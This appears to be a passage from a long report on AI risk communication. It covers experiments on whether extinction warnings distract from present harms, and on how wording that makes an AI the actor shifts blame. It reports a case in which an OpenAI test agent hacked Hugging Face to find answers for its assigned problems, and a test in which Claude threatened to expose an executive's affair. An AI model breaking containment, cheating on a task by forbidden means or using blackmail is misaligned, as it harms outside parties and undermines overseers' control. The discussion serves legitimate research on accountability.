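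People sometimes rank extinction first when they define a field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes Wikipedia's description of AI safety as "particularly concerned with existential risks posed by advanced AI models". This ranking is mild because it describes what researchers study and does not advise the public to ignore a missed alert. A campaigner who said that security lapses could wait would be ranking the risks much more clearly, but critics mostly complain about the emphasis on extinction, not about statements like that.

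The critics themselves often openly rank present harms first. A 2023 editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about doomsday and concluded by calling for "discussion about actual risks", as the philosopher Huw Price quotes it in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). Lennard (2026) states this ranking in the headline, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Members of Britain's House of Lords did not rule out catastrophe, but they warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

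Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, is harder to classify because he both ranks the risks and denies one of them. He wrote that "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies has made the situation worse", which puts present harms first, but he also told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030 at all. The back-seat article contained no comparable denial about climate change.

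### The cost of calling extinction a distraction

If ranking one risk above another reduces support for action on the lower-ranked risk, critics who call extinction a distraction are likely to reduce support for preventing AI catastrophe. In the back-seat experiments, Ecker and colleagues asked people to put an immediate problem ahead of a long-term global danger, which is closer to the critics' message than to an extinction warning.

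The critics' audience also tends to agree with them already. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that people were more concerned about AI's immediate risks than about existential ones. This could make people more willing to accept a ranking that puts present harms first, or it could mean there is little concern about extinction left to reduce.

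Many critics would accept less support for a ban on superintelligence, and some would welcome it. The shift might even be an improvement if present harms matter more, but experiments on persuasion can't settle whether they do. Critics should worry more about losing support for measures that address both present harms and catastrophic risks, such as isolating test systems and reporting escapes. A reader who has learned to treat escaped agents as science fiction may also lose interest in who missed the alert at OpenAI.

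### An experiment on ranking AI risks

No published experiment appears to have tested messages that explicitly rank one AI risk above another. Hoes and Gilardi showed each group headlines about only one kind of risk, or about AI's benefits. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 respondents of which themes, such as jobs, children and existential risk, had the most potential to mobilise people. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries evaluated proposals that prioritised either innovation or safety, not one risk over another.

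A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to six groups. One would read an article unrelated to AI, one would read only about extinction, and one would read only about a missed alert at an AI company. The other three would read about both dangers, with identical facts and a different final sentence:

| Group | Final sentence |
|---|---|
| Both risks, unranked | "Both problems need attention now." |
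| Extinction first | "Missed alerts will have to wait until we have dealt with extinction." |
| Lapses first | "Extinction will have to wait until we have dealt with missed alerts." |

Comparing the ranked versions with the unranked one would isolate the effect of ranking. Ecker and colleagues could not isolate it as well, because their control group read nothing and their two articles made different arguments.

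Everyone would then rate their worry about each danger separately and say how much they blamed the company and how much they supported specific measures, such as a legal deadline for reporting incidents and a limit on training the most powerful models. The researchers should also ask which danger the article had treated as more important, to catch readers who saw a ranking where there was none. Repeating the questions two weeks later would show whether any effect lasted.

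The experiment should be able to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, about half the size of the one on support for climate action. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, each group would need about 700 people, or 4,200 in total. This is practical, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 for their largest study.

If support for the reporting deadline fell only among people who read the extinction-first version, campaigners could avoid losing that support by changing a sentence, and there would be little reason to blame warnings that merely describe extinction. But if support was also lower among people who read about both dangers without a ranking than among people who read only about the missed alert, the distraction argument would be stronger than the climate experiments suggest.

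## Experiments on how AI risk messages change concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test so far of the argument that stories about extinction distract people from the harms AI already causes. In three online experiments in 2024, they showed people news headlines about AI and then asked them to rate its risks. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that the stories do not distract people, though the results are somewhat mixed and cover only part of the argument. Some defenders of extinction warnings nevertheless consider the matter closed. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reported that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true".

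### Three experiments with news headlines

The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to select a favorable result afterwards.

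One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. This may have made the extinction headlines calmer than many that people see.

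In the first experiment, people rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up two things, so in the second experiment they asked instead how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three questions.

The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read nothing. The 95 percent intervals are approximated from the published effects and P values. Where a P value rounds to 0.00, the table gives the widest interval consistent with that rounding. The last column corrects for the number of hypotheses tested (69 across the three experiments), because some would look significant by chance.

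| Risk | Question (scale) | Experiment | Change in points | Approximate interval | Corrected P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction and catastrophe | Capability (1–5) | First | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48 | below 0.01 |
| Extinction and catastrophe | Capability (1–5) | Third | +0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Extinction and catastrophe | Capability (1–10) | Third | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Present harms | Capability (1–5) | First | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | below 0.01 |
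| Present harms | Capability (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Present harms | Capability (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Present harms | Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Present harms | Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Present harms | Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| Present harms | Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

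The headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also went up, although only one increase was still significant after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi report the present harms as a group, so a rise in concern about jobs could hide a fall in concern about bias.

The one fall, in the second experiment, deserves more attention than it has received. People who had read about extinction thought that present harms would have less impact if they occurred. The P value was below 0.005 before correction and just above the usual threshold of 0.05 afterward. Such corrections reduce false positives but make a real fall easier to miss, which is the more serious mistake when the question is whether warnings do damage.

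People in the same experiment rated present harms as more likely, if anything. This fits the idea that a comparison with extinction makes other dangers look trivial but no less common. But the third experiment, which had more participants, found no such fall. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.05.

The questionnaire may also have hidden an effect of this kind, because everyone, including the people who had read no headlines, rated catastrophic risks as well as present harms. In the third experiment, participants rated every statement in random order, so many people in the control group were already thinking about extinction when they rated misinformation or job losses.

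### Whether the experiments could have missed a small fall

In the third experiment, the standard errors for present harms on the ten-point questions were between 0.13 and 0.15 points. An experiment has about an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times as large as its standard error, so this one could reliably detect a fall of about 0.4 points but would often have missed a fall of 0.2 points.

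If people's answers had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is plausible for a ten-point scale, 0.4 points is 0.16 standard deviations. The article that told Americans to give climate change lower priority reduced support for climate action by nearly twice that, so Hoes and Gilardi would probably have detected an effect that large. They could easily have missed an effect as small as the decline in Norwegians' worry about climate change during the pandemic, which was about 0.08 standard deviations. They would have needed about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

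The estimates are more reassuring than these figures. The third experiment's estimates for present harms were all slightly above zero, and their intervals make a fall of more than 0.2 points unlikely. A single set of headlines therefore probably does little to lower people's assessment of present harms. But an experiment with one exposure can't show whether small effects would add up or fade over years of headlines.

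### From ratings to accountability

None of the three questions measured how worried people were. In a caption to its press release about the research, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich claims that "we fear for our jobs more than we fear for our survival". Participants rated present harms from AI as more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two similarly. Someone can think job losses are far more likely than extinction and still be more afraid of extinction. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about the finite pool of worry and affect generalisation, which are theories about fear.

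The present harms that Hoes and Gilardi discuss, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, are also broad social problems. Participants in the experiments did not rate lapses such as a missed alert or a badly isolated test system, or say whether a particular company should answer for one. A realistic headline connecting extinction to such a lapse would have been hard to write in early 2024, but it is easy after the Hugging Face breach. Such a headline might well increase concern about lapses more than the 2024 headlines increased concern about bias.

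Some questions were more relevant to accountability. The earlier experiments asked about a petition for responsible AI development, and the second experiment also asked about support for AI governance. The published article does not analyse the answers, but Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so other researchers could check whether the extinction headlines made people less willing to sign. I think this would be more informative than another set of ratings, because signing a petition at least requires people to act.

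No published experiment appears to have tested whether an extinction warning changes support for making AI companies liable for damage, or demand for an investigation after an incident. Researchers could easily add such questions. For example, an experiment could show half the participants an extinction warning, then describe a real breach to everyone and ask whether a regulator should be able to demand the company's internal messages.

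Survey experiments are much less suited to studying editors and officials, because the researchers choose what participants read. Hoes was more careful about the limits of the research than some who cite her. In the University of Zurich's press release, she said only that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

### Reading about doomsday at greater length

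In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave some participants excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI, including a claim that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. They used this "Doomsday" condition mainly to check that a single reading session could change people's views. They analysed answers from 97 Americans who had passed a test on what they read, and compared each person's views before and after.

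Their results are Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The data favoured a change in people's view of AI's overall effect on society by about 147,000 to 1, and that view became more negative. They also favoured a loss of confidence in safety testing, by 37 to 1. But they favoured no change, by 7 to 1, in beliefs about AI replacing doctors, teachers and other workers. Reading about doomsday did not seem to make people take replacement less seriously, though several of these questions were about how good AI would become at the work, not whether people feared for their jobs.

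The result on safety testing matters most for operational accountability, but it is the less certain of the two changes. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order. If the later questions tended to produce more pessimistic answers, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever people had read. Participants who read neutral articles answered the same questionnaires and could have served as a comparison, but the researchers analysed only the change within the Doomsday group.

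If confidence in testing really did fall, some readers may want outside evaluators to repeat a company's tests, while others may decide that testing is hopeless and take no interest in whether the company did it properly. Hou and colleagues also asked people to rank who was responsible for harm in several short scenarios, and found mild evidence that the ranking of developers did not change.

### Which messages make people want to act

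A warning can change people's opinions without moving them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* is about the step from opinion to action, and its four authors run or advise campaigns. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, whose research identifies the groups most likely to take civic action over AI risks. Jai Bhambra works for Blue State and Rowan Emslie for the Centre for Future Generations. All four write openly that the public must be mobilised to demand regulation, and they consider human extinction a real possibility.

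In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. A typical person therefore saw each message three or four times, alongside different messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving everything a high score.

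Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and extinction came last overall. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The result is more credible because the researchers believe in the danger and presumably hoped to find that warning people about it works. However, they also had a stake in the winning themes, since their earlier research had identified jobs and children as the most promising.

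The method can only rank messages against one another, so a message may finish last because it moves nobody or because it moves people slightly less than 17 other good messages. Participants also chose the messages they found compelling in a survey, and nobody checked whether they later signed a petition or contacted a representative.

Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence could pull down its average. A line about an AI therapist did this to the mental health theme, which would have scored about zero without it. The wording of the extinction messages could also have hurt their score, but the researchers found that theme mattered more than style. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, which suggests that people do not dismiss all catastrophes. They may respond better when they can picture how the deaths would occur.

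The paper suggests several psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak, including reluctance to think about death and difficulty relating the danger to one's own life. It notes that nobody has tested these explanations for AI. It also argues from Google data that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and Britain's AI summit, and rose only in late August 2025, with news about suicides linked to chatbots. The paper acknowledges that search data are volatile, but this pattern suggests that a specific harm to a specific person can raise more interest in regulation than a warning of danger to everyone.

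These findings count against the distraction argument, because messages that move few people are unlikely to pull many of them away from other concerns. But a campaign that spends its money on extinction messages has less to spend on messages about jobs or children, and would win less support for regulation as a result. That would be a form of crowding out, caused by the campaign's budget rather than the public's limited capacity for worry. The test took place nine months before the Hugging Face breach, when campaigners could cite fewer real events in support of extinction warnings.

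### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of about 180 audience members gave at the start and end of a book event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience had the last 13 minutes.

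The audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming that nobody did much to restrain the companies building it. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, which exaggerates the change because people chose from seven broad bands and the median could only jump from one band to the next. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

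The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their minds the most. Nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 lowered their estimate and none raised it.

The survey had no control group because it was part of a public lecture where everyone heard the same discussion. The increase may show that Soares was persuasive, but people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may also feel some pressure to agree, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who stayed to answer the second. The organisers could have allocated seats by lottery and surveyed the people who missed out, which would at least have shown how much opinions change without the talk.

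Even with a control group, the event would provide little evidence about distraction, because the survey had no questions about present harms. The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording.

### Polls before and after the summer of 2026

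Polls can't isolate the effect of a warning, but they can show whether everyday concerns about AI fell sharply while extinction was in the news. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives. The share expecting harm in their daily lives had hardly changed since Quinnipiac's previous AI poll in March, which preceded the Hugging Face breach and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

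A strong crowding-out effect should have lowered the share of people expecting harm in their daily lives, and a strong spread of fear should have raised it. Neither change is visible, but the two effects could have cancelled each other out. The break-ins themselves also gave people a new reason to expect harm. The question is very general, so someone answering it could be thinking of scams, electricity bills or a lost job.

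In September, at the height of the alarm over Coxon's warning, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans were still worried about AI taking jobs and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Concern that AI will end humanity has grown mainly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026, 61 percent of liberals were concerned, compared with 44 percent of conservatives. If warnings alone had caused the increase, conservatives should have become more concerned too, since they heard much the same warnings. The change of president between the two surveys may explain some of the difference, because liberals are less likely to trust Donald Trump's administration to control AI.

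YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide on a question that did not mention extinction, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. The two sets of figures suggest that people who fear extinction also tend to take AI's risks seriously in general, but they don't show that one concern produced the other.

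Some press coverage exaggerated the poll findings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, used the much stronger word "terrified" to describe the results of a Politico poll on the same subject. People can believe that a disaster is possible without being terrified of it.

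Americans also wanted tighter control of AI companies while extinction warnings were at their most prominent. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. At 86 percent, support for the standards could not have been much higher without the talk of extinction.

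People can support standards without demanding that OpenAI explain a particular missed alert. Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose agents. The poll had no option for people whose main concern is a company carelessly letting an agent escape.

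## Blame when the machine is described as the actor

Agency language is wording that makes an AI system the actor, as in "the agent went rogue". It often appears beside extinction warnings, and critics tend to attack the two together, but a writer can use either without the other. These invented sentences show the combinations:

| | The company is the actor | The AI system is the actor |
|---|---|---|
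| No extinction warning | "OpenAI let a test system reach the internet." | "The agent escaped onto the internet." |
| Extinction warning | "OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone." | "AI could escape and kill everyone." |

The system is the actor only in the sentences on the right. Some warnings, such as the 2023 statement about "the risk of extinction from AI", have no actor.

Extinction warnings might still lead people to describe AI as an actor. Hou and colleagues asked people to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading about catastrophic risks, and people used more human-like wording for the chatbot after the reading. The researchers call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor they report is only about 2.7 to 1. The reading also included Anthropic's account of a test in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's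 affair. People may have picked up the wording from that story, regardless of how they viewed the danger.

### Experiments on wording

Grammar can change how much people blame someone for an accident. In an experiment by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky, some people read that a Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" and set fire to a tablecloth, while others read that "the candle toppled". The first group blamed her more and held her liable for more of the damage.

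Petersen and Almor (2025) looked for a similar effect with AI in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They had 122 students read about a program whose medical advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, "Dr. A.I. made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", and the text presented the program as something the company had designed. The students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

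The company's average responsibility score was 72 when the AI was described as the actor and 69 when it was described as an instrument, so agency language did not visibly protect the company. The AI's averages were 50 and 49. Petersen and Almor still concluded that agency language lowered the company's responsibility, because they found such an effect (p = 0.036) in a statistical model that also included people's experience with AI. In that model the effect was stronger among people with more experience, the opposite of what they had predicted. Because the effect does not appear in the averages and its pattern was unexpected, it needs to be tested in another experiment before anyone relies on it.

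The design may also have hidden a real effect. Both versions ended with families preparing to sue the company, which gave every reader a reason to hold it responsible. The candle experiment compared a sentence with a human culprit to one without, whereas neither account of Dr. A.I. described a mistake by anyone at the company. Omitting the people involved may do more harm than describing the machine as the actor.

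In a larger test, Hou and colleagues gave 718 people articles about either language models or recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix. Some articles described the technology in human-like terms, including a line about how models "think and make the decisions they do", and others used neutral wording. Before and after reading, people ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for harm in short scenarios. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about allergies. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the data favoured the conclusion that wording had no effect on any of the three rankings.

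This experiment is better evidence than the Dr. A.I. study, but for a different question. Participants read articles that explained how the technology works and did not describe an incident. They then all judged scenarios with the same wording, so the experiment tested whether human-like language in one text affects judgements about another. A reader of a story about a rogue agent, by contrast, judges the incident described in that same story.

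No one appears to have published the most relevant experiment. Researchers could show people the same account of the Hugging Face breach under one of three headlines, "Rogue AI agent hacks Hugging Face", "OpenAI's AI agent hacks Hugging Face" or "OpenAI fails to contain AI agent", and ask how much they blame OpenAI. If people blamed OpenAI more under the second headline than the first, editors could fix much of the problem by adding the company's name.

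### Seeing a mind in the machine

Other experiments have varied how human the AI itself seems. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, first asked 180 people about incidents based on real ones, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. Participants divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government, and gave the AI only about 8 percent on average. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it more responsibility and the company less, but this was only a correlation.

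Joo then made the AI more human for some participants and not for others. In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI that had put high-status people first for COVID-19 vaccines or censored important news. For some of them it was a tall 30-year-old who had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. In another, 101 people read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old, and for some of them it was Tony, a "fun-loving guy" who played the guitar. The two experiments measured blame differently:

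| How people assigned blame | AI, plain | AI, human-like | Company, plain | Company, human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings from 1 to 7 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Shares adding up to 100 percent | 5.8 | 10.2 | 29.5 | 23.2 |

The human-like AI attracted more blame both times. The company's blame fell only when the shares had to add up to 100 percent. When blame was rated separately, the company's rose slightly, though not significantly (p = 0.08). Surveys that make people name their biggest worry force a similar trade-off, because choosing one worry rules out the others.

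The fall in the company's share is also weaker evidence than it looks. The fall was 0.34 standard deviations, and its p value of 0.045 came from a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the expected direction. Joo had not predicted which party would escape blame, so a two-tailed test would have been more appropriate, with a p value of about 0.09. The programmer's share rose slightly. Together, the company, its AI management team and the programmer received 83 percent of the blame with the plain AI and 79 percent with Tony.

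Some people blame the machine as well as the humans involved. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants who thought a machine could be at fault blamed it about as much as they blamed its designer and user.

Whether blame has a fixed total depends on who is judging. A newspaper reader can be furious with both OpenAI and its agent, but a jury that divides fault by percentage has only 100 percent to assign. Blaming the machine is therefore potentially more useful to a company in court than in the newspapers.

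### Autonomy and the developer

A company might also escape blame because its system seemed to act on its own. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied this with a story in which a user tells an AI to make money and the AI hacks into bank accounts. Fifty people rated blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, giving the AI 78 and the user 45.

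Carro and Lagnado later added a developer to the story and showed it to 159 people. In one version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had learned from tests that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the user asked only for money, the AI chose to hack, and the developer had not run the tests. Participants blamed the AI much more when it chose the crime itself (68 compared with 49). Blame for the developer was 82 compared with 78, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

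The AI's independence therefore did not appear to help the developer. The comparison is imperfect because the developer's conduct changed along with the AI's. Skipping the tests might have seemed worse than ignoring their results, which could have offset any reduction in blame from the AI's independence. Readers of both versions also knew exactly what the developer had done wrong, unlike someone who reads only that an agent hacked a bank. If this detail kept the developer's blame high, reporters can protect accountability better by finding and describing the lapse than by avoiding verbs such as "chose".

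### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on a person who worked with the machine but had limited control over it, instead of on the company. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, quotes her as saying that blaming this person protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". The review describes a similar problem for journalists, who remain formally accountable for what they publish but have less control over how AI produces it.

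Blaming the worker closest to a failure is different from blaming the machine, and describing the machine as the actor may even reduce it. Suppose a company assigns one engineer to watch thousands of agent actions an hour, and the engineer misses the one that matters. Saying "the agent went rogue" excuses both the engineer and the company. Saying "an engineer missed the alert" names a human as the actor, as critics of "rogue" would like, but leaves out whoever decided that one engineer was enough.

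*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people assign more responsibility to a human whose partner is an AI than to one whose partner is another human. In the first of four studies, 302 people imagined belonging to a two-member team at a bank that had discriminated in processing loans, with no indication of which member was at fault. Those with an AI partner rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those with a human partner. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points across the four studies (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations) and appeared whether people judged themselves or someone else. Nyilasy and colleagues attributed the difference to a belief that AI has less autonomy than a human colleague.

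An older experiment seems to contradict this. Shank, DeSanti and Maninger (2019), in *When Are Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?*, used four real cases in which an AI had done something people would consider immoral, and varied who made the decision. People found less fault with a human who monitored an AI than with one who acted alone or who received an AI's recommendation. But Shank and colleagues compared a monitor with someone acting alone, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. Both results could be right if having an AI partner reduces a person's blame, but by less than having a human partner would. Monitoring a system would then reduce a person's blame more than acting on its advice would.

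An AI system cannot be a defendant, so in court its share of the blame has to go to someone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines where that share goes. In the study, 199 Americans each acted as jurors in two of four cases, involving a faked kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI could not legally be at fault and divided the fault again.

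Thirty-six percent of jurors blamed the AI in at least one case. One of them assigned 15 percent of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the AI, 40 percent to the company, 35 percent to the user and 10 percent to the victim. With the AI removed, the juror lowered the company's share to 30 percent and raised the user's to 45 percent and the victim's to 25 percent.

How common this was depends on how the AI's share of the blame should be reassigned. If the company should take all of it, jurors gave some to others in 73 percent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI. If the company, the victim and the user should split it in proportion to the blame they already had, jurors gave the victim or the user too much in 27 percent. The second figure is the better measure of bias in the company's favour, since jurors who keep the proportions the same aren't favouring anyone. Some of the changes may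 have been ordinary second thoughts, though, because no group of jurors reconsidered a case with the AI still included.

American courts can already address this problem with human workers by adding an at-fault employee's share of the blame to the employer's. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to the employee and 45 percent to the employer. The court combined the shares, and the total of 64 percent put the employer above the 60 percent threshold at which it could have to pay all the damages. Applying the same rule to AI agents would stop jurors from shifting the machine's share to a victim.

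The Hugging Face breach differs from these four cases because OpenAI built the models, set the task and ran the test. There was no outside user to blame, so the most likely crumple zones are OpenAI's staff and Hugging Face, whose defences the agent got through.

### The dispute over "rogue"

The Associated Press, whose guidance many newsrooms follow, warned journalists in September 2026 that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". It told them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. Anika Collier Navaroli, who writes a column on technology and journalism, supported the warning in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026). Navaroli argues that AI companies hide flaws people designed into their products by describing those products as human-like, and that journalists who borrow the language add to the problem.

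Navaroli compared the agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by remembering from an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and room number. Nobody would say the child had "escaped containment". The comparison puts responsibility on the adults, but it also shows why the behaviour needs describing. Nobody had told the child to work out the password, and a hotel that wants to keep children offline needs to know how the child did it.

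In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward objected to calling the agent "rogue" on different grounds. He argued that it had done what OpenAI asked, but had cheated. OpenAI had told it to solve a set of hacking problems, and it broke into Hugging Face to find the answers. Woodward also thought it "probably slightly reckless in some ways" to let the agent get so far.

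Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that "rogue" is accurate if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but wrong if it means that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. He said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. He added that a company building AI has to be able to contain it, so he was hardly excusing OpenAI.

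Hobbhahn's description is better. Woodward is right that the agent was pursuing its assigned task, but "it did what it was told" omits its use of forbidden means, which is what engineers most need to understand. A company can fix a bad instruction by rewriting it. If an agent pursues a permitted goal by forbidden means, the company needs stronger isolation and monitoring that covers whole series of actions, because each step may seem harmless alone. When OpenAI announced that it had added such monitoring, Stephen Casper of Harvard inferred that the company had lacked it before. He thought it should be standard.

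Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, argued that "rogue" implies breaking a prohibition, and that OpenAI did not appear to have prohibited its agents from hacking into outside servers. He was writing about later disclosures that agents collecting routine data had got into Australian and American government databases. His evidence was mostly indirect, including a post in which Sam Altman mentioned a review of agents' internet access. Calling the agents either "rogue" or mere tools obscures whether OpenAI failed to set a rule, as Higgins's argument implies, or failed to enforce one that the agents got around.

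Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, made the best-known argument for the tool view on 25 September. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reported that Ferguson saw human-like language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson said nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" when a tool does what someone told it to do.

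The remark puts responsibility where critics of the "accountability sink" want it, and it came from an official whose agency was investigating OpenAI. But it applies only when the tool does what someone told it to do. If a chainsaw starts by itself, people do ask what to do about the chainsaw, and then who made it.

Ferguson's principle of looking past the tool to the person giving instructions can also protect developers. In 2024 he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, because other people would be the ones misusing it. The principle counts against OpenAI in the Hugging Face case only because OpenAI was giving the instructions itself.

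The claim that nobody directed an agent can matter legally. At a Senate hearing on "rogue AI", the law professor Paul Ohm pointed out that the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer. If no employee intended the break-in, the law may not apply to anyone. Ohm thought hacking laws were badly suited to agents, though he did not regard agents as independent of their creators. Changing the word "rogue" in news stories would not fix this problem with the laws.

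Reporters can state both what the agent did and what the company failed to do, as in "An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI had failed to isolate." Adding technical detail about the system may not make it seem less human, though. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti found that people who received information about an AI's algorithm saw more of a mind in it and in turn attributed more wrongdoing to it.

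### Foreseeability and companies' own warnings

If a company's executives have warned that AI could escape human control, the company cannot easily claim that an escape was unforeseeable. The warnings would then be evidence against the company, which is potentially the strongest reply to the argument that extinction warnings protect companies.

The law of negligence makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. An American plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused an injury, that the breach and the injury were closely enough connected, and that damages resulted. Foreseeability matters mainly in deciding whether there was a breach and whether the connection was close enough. A reasonable company takes precautions against dangers it could anticipate. A company that fails to do so is usually liable only for the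 kinds of harm that made its conduct careless, though it need not have foreseen the exact sequence of events.

The judge Learned Hand expressed the first part as a formula in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about an unattended barge that broke loose. A defendant is careless if

*B < P × L*

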